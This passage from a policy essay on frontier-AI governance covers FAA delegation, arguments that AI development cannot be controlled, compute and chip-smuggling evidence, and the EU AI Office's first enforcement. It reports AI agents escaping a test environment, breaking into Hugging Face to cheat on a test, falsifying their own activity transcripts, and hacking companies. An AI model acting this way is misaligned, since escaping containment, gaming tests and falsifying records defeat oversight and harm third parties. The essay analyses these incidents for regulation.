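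Alternating weeks gave the FAA a useful comparison between its inspections and Boeing's, somewhat like the repeat measurements that caught dishonest auditors in Gujarat. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and similar results could mean that both teams were equally good or that they were missing the same defects. The door plug is a reminder of the second possibility. Moving inspectors to earlier stages of production therefore makes sense, because they can see bolts that are hidden by the end.

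The July decision covers individual new aircraft, as the magazine Airways points out. Boeing has not regained the power to approve its designs without the FAA. Checking individual aircraft could have caught the missing bolts if done early enough, but not the flaw in MCAS, which was part of the approved design. The months of matching results are therefore no evidence about whether Boeing would now disclose a dangerous feature of a new design.

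### When better-informed firms should have more discretion

The MAX case confirmed the premise that manufacturers know more than their regulator. Boeing's test pilot had discovered the danger in 2012, and its representatives had asked the right questions. That knowledge justified letting Boeing's engineers run the tests, but not letting Boeing choose which results the FAA saw. A full FAA review would have required thousands of specialists the agency did not have. Requiring Boeing to report the simulator result would have added almost no work, and it might have led the FAA to question the assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

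Delegation therefore works best when the regulator can check the firm's disclosures, when employees can report problems without risking their careers, and when the regulator keeps enough experts to understand those disclosures and reports. The 2020 law strengthened the first two. The third is harder to meet, because an agency that delegates most of its technical work gives its own engineers fewer chances to learn. If the FAA responds to a shortage of expertise by delegating more, the shortage will get worse.

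Developers of frontier AI models also know far more about their products than regulators do, but most of the other conditions that made delegation workable in aviation are weak or missing. The FAA has detailed design standards and has amended its rules for large aircraft more than 130 times. AI developers that test their own models, which in America is largely voluntary, often have to define what counts as dangerous as well as judge whether a model meets that definition. Unlike authorised representatives in aviation, their testers have no duty to act for the regulator. Outsiders such as METR can sometimes check the testers' work, but only on terms the developer accepts.

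Aviation regulators can also learn from millions of flights a year and from public crash investigations, while AI regulators have no comparable record of failures. No government can recall an open-weight model the way the FAA could ground every MAX in the United States.

AI regulators may have one advantage over aviation regulators. Repeating an aircraft's flight tests takes aircraft, pilots and months of work, whereas a second team can cheaply repeat a test such as AISI's on the same AI model as soon as it has access. A government could therefore leave routine testing to developers and have its own evaluators examine the most dangerous capabilities, if developers had to report new ones.

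## The claim that frontier AI development cannot be controlled

The FAA could rely on Boeing's engineers because Boeing could not sell an airliner without the agency's certificate. Frontier AI developers work in several countries, and many can publish a model without anyone's approval. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that, as a result, no government or treaty can control what they build. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, wrote the paper for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford.

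Koonin gives the fullest recent version of the futility argument about AI, but applies it only to the research and large-scale training that produce more capable models. Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, and notes that many already do.

### Koonin's three premises

The first premise is that AI development cannot be verified in the ways that weapons development can. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium and enrichment plants, which inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. Biological weapons are harder to spot, but companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences. Koonin claims that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined AI developer, that the same data centres also serve advertisers and weather forecasters, that researchers publish their methods, and that anyone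 can copy a finished model in seconds.

Koonin's second premise is that states abandon agreements that require large sacrifices. Governments have repeatedly missed or withdrawn from their climate commitments, and AI brings military advantages as well as economic ones, so states would be more tempted to cheat on an AI treaty. Outsiders could see whether a democracy was complying, but an authoritarian state could ignore the treaty in secret, so it would restrain the countries that worry Koonin least.

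The third premise concerns domestic politics. Most countries gave up little by forgoing nuclear weapons, whereas limits on AI might delay cancer diagnoses, new drugs and better harvests. Koonin expects the people who would benefit from these advances to be too numerous and vocal for any government to resist for long.

Koonin calls some controls both futile and counterproductive, a combination Hirschman taught readers to distrust. The two claims are compatible here because they concern different developers. A rule could fail to bind foreign developers and still slow domestic ones, which would leave the lead to countries with less public oversight.

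### What Koonin would still regulate

Koonin rejects a comprehensive treaty and any requirement that developers get approval before release. But he wants the government to require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a public body. He also supports the idea of supervisors who, like bank examiners, stay in regular contact with a firm and can order it to fix problems early. In June 2026 the federal scheme for sharing models with government evaluators was voluntary, so Koonin was asking for more federal regulation of developers than existed.

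Other proposals include public funding for defending infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Koonin also favours narrow international agreements on autonomous weapons, on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and on attacks against nuclear command systems.

Two of these proposals are hard to reconcile with the premises. If a supervisor orders a developer to fix a dangerous model and the developer has not done so by the release date, the supervisor must either allow the release or block it, and blocking it is close to the approval power that Koonin rejects. The narrow agreements would also face the verification problem. Koonin bases them on DNA screening, which works because somebody has to manufacture the DNA. But by Koonin's own account, a team training a model to design pathogens would look like a team training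 one to design medicines.

August (2026), who audits AI systems for a living, is just as doubtful in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that anyone will stop the AI race. August still wants governments to make developers register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and give independent auditors access to their testing environments.

### What outsiders can see

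The largest AI development sites have an observable footprint, contrary to the claim that AI development has none. Epoch AI finds and measures AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements, without any right to inspect them. At the end of November 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The table shows the five with the most power and one in China. The table gives computing capacity as the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit.

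| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | Capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The group often infers a site's power from visible cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used similar evidence for the Chinese site, so the method does not depend on American openness. But it misses much of the world's AI computing capacity.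 The sites the group tracked held an estimated 44% of that capacity in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some frontier developers, however, are mainly renters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. It estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and five leading developers together used about 6.1 million.

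A satellite can find a building but cannot show what the computers inside are doing, and a single training run may need only a small part of a big site. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that OpenAI used 66 trillion trillion calculations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 23,000 of them, or less than 2% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, could do that in 12 weeks.

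Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released five months later, took an estimated 5.8 trillion trillion calculations. On the same assumptions, Moonshot would have needed about 2,000 chips. At the efficiency of the sites in the table, those chips would draw 2 to 4 megawatts, whereas Epoch AI mostly looks for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts. Developers also use many chips for experiments before the final run, so a whole project is bigger than these figures suggest. Still, someone repeating last year's work could hide it in an ordinary commercial data centre, but not in a bedroom, as Koonin imagines.

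The verification premise is therefore much stronger for followers than for leaders. Any government can work out which few companies have enough chips to train a model far beyond existing ones, but it can't tell from outside whether one of them has started or whether a smaller company is catching up.

The owner of the chips is better placed to find out, since it knows who rents them and for how long. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) makes use of this by requiring data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns them. Under the rule, exporters also need a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt, so someone must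 distinguish a shop's computing from a frontier developer's. Koonin thinks this is impossible from the outside. A data centre can check its contracts and usage records, but a customer can lie about what it is training.

Koonin also warns that developers who dislike supervision could move abroad or publish their models. Moving would be slow, because most of the largest sites are in the United States and a developer would need export licences to equip new sites in many other countries. Publishing a model takes minutes, but a company that sells access to its best model would be giving away its main product.

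Chips could become a less useful checkpoint for a different reason. Early in 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were beginning to gain more from letting models reason for longer than from training them on more data. If so, laws that identify dangerous models by the size of the training run would miss some of them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10 trillion trillion calculations to train it. Kimi K2.5 falls below that threshold, although it scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, close to GPT-5's 150. But frontier developers still want more chips. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

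### Chip supply and smuggling

Export controls on chips rely on the small number of companies that can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

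Finished chips are easier to smuggle. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated how many reached China illegally up to the end of 2025, in two ways:

1. The researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. They then allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of about 530,000.
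2. They multiplied the number of illicit sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

Their combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The researchers used a median of 25% for that share, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

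Court cases describe how smugglers allegedly get past inspectors. Fortune (2026) reports that federal prosecutors in Florida accused two men of using a fake property company to send Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegation in the indictment that inspectors who came to count the servers saw dummies because the real ones had already gone. A broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

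These figures fit an inefficiency argument better than a futility argument. Smugglers clearly get chips past the controls, but smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the maker's price, so even buyers who evade the controls can pay much more. If smuggled chips are a third of China's total, the country had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone. Nobody can say how many it would have had without controls. Chinese developers have also built strong models despite the shortage, so limiting a country's chips does not keep it out of the field.

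The US government has itself weakened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could allow up to a million chips to be exported. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so legal sales on that scale would exceed the median estimate of all chips smuggled through the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

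The November rule, by contrast, tightened controls. It took effect on the 19th, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Officials chose those countries because of the risk that chips would be sent on to China. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power abroad legally. Much of what looked like weak enforcement was a gap in the earlier rules, which officials could close by rewriting them. It is less clear whether they can detect violations of the new rule, because detection depends on honest answers from many more data centres.

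### How far behind open-weight models are

Chip controls can limit what developers train next, but they can't affect open-weight models that are already public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared such models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. It tested them on 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely.

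The strongest open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

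Other measurements give somewhat different lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, and *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
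| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that published tests overstate what open-weight models can do, perhaps because their developers train on similar questions. Even the longest of these lags is under a year. If the October figure holds, someone will release an open-weight model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did to AISI's hardest network by about the middle of 2027. But AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump closed models made in April 2026.

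Training a model to a given level of capability takes less computation over time, which helps followers catch up. OpenAI used an estimated 21 trillion trillion calculations to train the version of GPT-4 it released in March 2023, which scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took a fifth as many and scores 146. Running a model of a given capability also takes less hardware over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

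This is the best evidence for Koonin's view. The leading open-weight developers in these comparisons are Chinese, so an American rule on releases would not bind them. A rule that restricts only American models would probably gain months of delay, as the encryption controls of the 1990s gained years, and its value depends on what happens in that time.

### Would governments keep to costly rules?

Koonin's second premise applies most strongly to treaties that need the consent of the states they restrain. Chip controls do not need China's consent, but they do need the help of transit countries such as Malaysia, for which enforcing American rules is a burden with little obvious benefit. The November rule is meant to change that by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, though it is too early to tell whether the threat will work. The decision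 to sell H200s to China supports Koonin better than any foreign example, because the government with the most to gain from the controls relaxed them within a few years.

The third premise equates restraint with giving up AI, which few of the rules under discussion in Washington would require. A two-month wait before the release of a frontier model would delay its benefits by two months, and oncologists and farmers could keep using existing models in the meantime. An indefinite halt would face the opposition Koonin describes, but a testing requirement would probably annoy too few people to provoke it.

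Koonin also wrote in June 2026 that public resistance was overwhelmingly about how people use AI and did not extend to its development. This was soon out of date. August recounts that the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates called in July for a global slowdown in AI development, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies then asked the US government to prepare for a possible pause. Both petitions are aimed at development, though petitions are much easier to produce than laws and these may come to nothing.

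### Resilience or non-proliferation

If dangerous capabilities are going to spread, governments can try to limit who gets them or reduce the damage they do. The first approach, *non-proliferation*, includes export controls, licences for developers and bans on publishing certain models. The second, *resilience*, includes patching software, screening DNA orders and keeping hospitals running during an attack.

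The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt that governments can enforce non-proliferation when the knowledge is so widespread, and they fear that trying would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failures would affect everyone. They also think many safeguards are in the wrong place. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the link in the message.

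This is persuasive for fraud, where each attack does limited damage and defenders can learn from the last one. It is less persuasive for an engineered pathogen, which could kill many people before anyone had adapted. Koonin, who also prefers resilience, concedes that AI is weakening DNA screening, one of the existing defences, because it can help people design dangerous sequences that screening would not recognise.

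Defenders may also be slower than attackers. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company's chief executive believes that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, told the outlet that this was overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

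Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, used a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, to propose a way to combine the two approaches. Toner calls the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available an *adaptation buffer*. The cost of reproducing a capability falls steadily, so permanently denying access to it would require ever more intrusive controls. But the delay is predictable enough for society to prepare. AISI likewise describes the lag it measured as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

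The benefit of a buffer depends on both its length and how quickly defenders repair vulnerable systems. Suppose that a new model can exploit a flaw in a million computer systems, and that defenders repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. A four-month buffer would leave 66% of the systems vulnerable, and a seven-month buffer would leave 48%. If defenders repaired 20% each month, those figures would fall to 41% and 21%. In this example, doubling the repair rate helps more than extending the buffer by three months, and doing both helps far more than either alone. The buffer doesn't help if defenders make no repairs, or if they can't use the model that finds the flaws.

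Resilience is therefore a poor argument for having no controls. Someone has to tell defenders that a capability exists, as Koonin's reporting duties would require, and a rule that delays its spread gives them longer to respond. But a government that restricts models and neglects repairs wastes that extra time.

### Acting before a capability spreads

Futility arguments usually predict that controls will eventually stop working. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use the same prediction to argue for acting early, since control may be possible only before a capability spreads. They compare AI with an epidemic. Closing a border may work while there are few cases, when officials still know little about the disease. By the time they know much more, the disease has spread and closing the border achieves much less. The case for strong intervention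 can therefore weaken over time even as the evidence of danger improves.

Koonin comes close to accepting this reply. After describing how AI erodes the controls on biological weapons, Koonin urges governments to get AI policy right "before the window closes further".

A drawback of this reply is that a government that acts early will restrict many models that would have done no harm. Suppose that testing an open-weight model before release costs $20 million, including the cost of delay, and that one model in 20 has a capability that would do $2 billion of damage if it spread. Suppose also that the test catches half of these models and that their developers then keep them private for good. Each test then prevents $50 million of harm on average, which is more than it costs, while the same test after release would prevent none.

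Now suppose a foreign developer will publish an equivalent model six months later. The test would only delay the harm. If defenders can use the six months to prevent a quarter of it, the expected benefit falls to $12.5 million. The government should not require the test unless it can lengthen the delay, speed up the repairs or pick out the riskiest models. If the possible damage were $20 billion, the test would be worth requiring even for a six-month delay.

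Before acting early, a government therefore needs to estimate the harm and how much time a rule would gain. By the same reasoning, a restriction should probably end once anyone can download a model with the restricted capability. Holding back other models with that capability then delays nothing, and the government would do better to have its evaluators work on capabilities that have not yet spread.

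## The EU AI Office and its first months of enforcement

A regulator needs the legal power to investigate developers, and enough staff to use it, to stop a dangerous capability before it spreads. The European Union has created far more legal power than capacity to use it. Its AI Act placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but for the first year nobody could fine them for a breach. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Four months later, it had sent developers several sets of questions but had announced no orders or fines.

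According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical incidents, and loss of human control.

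### What the Office can do

The main powers come from four articles of the Act, which Gao describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) gives the ceiling on fines.

| Power | What the Office may do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Requests from 24 August onwards |
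| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, with access to its internals if necessary | None |
| Measures (Article 93) | Order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model | None |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Office can also fine a company merely for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

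The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. Officials can demand a model's source code and trained parameters, and at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would make it harder for the company to prepare for the tests. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations, and must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. Unlike METR, the AI Office can evaluate a model without the developer's agreement.

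A fine takes longer because the Commission has to open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. But in an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it has preliminarily found that the developer broke the law.

### Which unit has 36 people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported, days before the powers took effect, that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. That figure is roughly right for the unit but too low for enforcement as a whole. A Commission official told Soares (2026), for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

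The safety unit develops the tests for dangerous models, while the compliance unit investigates companies and administers penalties, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?*. In June the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The 36 people are therefore almost certainly the safety unit, counted on a different day or in a slightly different way. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units' combined staff at 71.

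About 70 people is still very few, given that the FAA had 45 overseeing Boeing alone. The AI Office has to supervise every frontier developer that sells in Europe, and its compliance unit also handles banned uses of AI and labels on AI-generated content. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

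Money alone may not fill the Office's posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of its staff left for AISI, its British counterpart, which began with more than twice the Office's €46.5 million budget and without much of the usual civil service bureaucracy. The Office can partly make up for its size by drawing on outside expertise. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

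### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when agents running on them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, so a developer may unknowingly give a regulator false records of such an incident. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests.

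Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, as Gao recounts. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). LawAI also reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office, so the Office apparently did not learn of it from the blog post.

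Benifei's underlying complaint still holds after the correction, because in both accounts the EU knew only what OpenAI chose to tell it. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it told the Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

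### What counts as a serious incident

Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the Office without undue delay. This duty is a cheap form of detection, since the developer does most of the work. But the Act's definition covers only incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
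- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this list for finished AI products, such as a system that sorts job applications. They added the rules on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT and did not adapt the definition. LawAI concludes that only "serious harm to property" could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

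The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and so does the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Neither document binds a court. The wording leaves some doubt whether it covers attacks *by* a model as well as attacks on one. The guidelines mention models that copy themselves out of a secure environment, which suggests that it does.

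Another dispute concerns unreleased models. The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July during the incident, was also involved. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the other model's role. If an unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not disclosing the incident.

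This uncertainty lowers the expected penalty, just as weak detection does. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer €5 million in extra scrutiny and delay. If it stays silent, the incident has a 20% chance of coming to light, and the fine would be €50 million. The expected penalty is €10 million, so the developer reports. Now suppose its lawyers see only a 40% chance that the duty covers the incident. The expected penalty falls to €4 million, and the developer stays silent. To restore the original expected penalty without clarifying the law, the Office would have to raise the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%, which would be far harder than rewriting a definition.

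LawAI recommends that the Office amend its guidelines to explicitly cover attacks by models and to clarify when developers must report near misses. It also suggests protecting companies that report from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. This protection would reduce the €5 million cost of reporting in the example. But a complete exemption would protect even a developer whose carelessness caused the incident, so a reduced fine might be better. Amended guidelines would still not bind a court, and only legislators can settle the definition permanently.

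### The first requests for information

On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article for a privacy professionals' association. Virkkunen later described three topics: security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of; testing by outsiders; and how companies monitor the use of their models.

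The inquiries into the summer's incidents became more formal in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and requested more, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. That question bears on the argument for less intervention, because such models would make the Office's own task harder.

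By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Four months is short for a case of this kind, so the absence of a fine is weak evidence that the Office is ineffective.

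The Office's biggest obstacle in these cases may be the Act itself, which generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, and some legal writers hold that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development. Other lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, extra inspectors would not help, because the Office would have no authority over the stage at which these models caused damage. That would be a reason to change the Act's scope.

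### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

While the Office was preparing to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which require companies to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These rules had been due to apply from August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

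The Commission's proposal gave all three of the usual reasons for such a delay. Technical standards were late, and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not yet in place. The Commission argued that, mainly because of these two problems, companies would face much higher compliance costs if the original date stood.

The standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without one, it has to guess what an inspector will accept. According to Lawfare, the original proposal tied the start of the rules to the readiness of these standards and of the bodies that check products, and set December 2027 as the latest start date for the first group of systems.

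Enforcement was also short of inspectors. Member states were supposed to name a single contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but Gao, citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026. Naming a contact point requires no knowledge of AI, so the delay is due more to slow governments than to the pace of the technology.

Supporters of the Omnibus, including much of European industry, argue that companies should not have to spend money on requirements that nobody has yet specified, and that a rule without standards or inspectors would mostly produce paperwork. This inefficiency argument is reasonable for a short delay. Digital rights groups reply that job applicants and borrowers will go unprotected for another 16 months or more, and that companies have learned to lobby for further delays. The postponement also rewards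 governments for missing their own deadlines. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), fear of losing competitiveness had also slowed the Act's implementation.

The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It left the Office's powers over general-purpose models intact. The EU delayed rules for everyday uses, where a regulator can often recognise a bad decision, but kept its timetable for frontier models, where detection is hardest. If growing capability had been the reason for the delay, the argument for doing less would have supported the opposite choice.

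### What a small office can change

The threat of losing access to the European market may deter large developers more than the threat of a fine. Suppose a developer earns €10 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. The maximum fine would be €300 million. An order that kept all its models off the EU market for three months would cost it €500 million in sales, and in an emergency the Commission could impose such an order much sooner than a fine. The Commission would need evidence and lawyers to do this, but not thousands of inspectors.

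Developers may doubt that the Commission would take their models off the EU market, because European companies and public services would lose tools they rely on and the US government might retaliate. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Such pressure is a form of what Glaeser and Shleifer call subversion. A narrower order, such as holding back one new model until its developer has fixed a particular fault, would harm Europeans less and so be a more credible threat. For an open-weight model, the order would have to come before release.

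Disclosure duties suit a small office because they shift work to companies, but they also give companies control over what officials see. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Boeing case supports their request, because the FAA's system worked until the company had a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI reported one incident but not another, which suggests that the duty has some influence on developers, though OpenAI could hardly have kept the reported incident secret for long because Hugging Face knew about it.

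The Office could verify each developer's safety reports by checking a few of the results, as with the backchecks in Gujarat. It could demand access to the same model and have its own staff or outside experts repeat the tests to catch invented or careless results. With only a handful of leading developers to cover, 38 people could probably manage this.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Lukyanov's capacity trap is one reason to think so. The Office has been sending requests since August, but developers have not yet seen it check any of the answers. They would learn more about the Office's capacity from a completed evaluation of one frontier model, even if it found nothing wrong, than from another round of letters.

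## Voluntary testing and mandatory safety bills in the United States

The EU has given a small office strong powers over frontier developers. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the federal testing centre has an even smaller budget and cannot make a company do anything. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory tests, incident reports and limits on how fast developers may proceed, but Congress had enacted none of these by early December 2026.

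### Federal policy at the end of 2026

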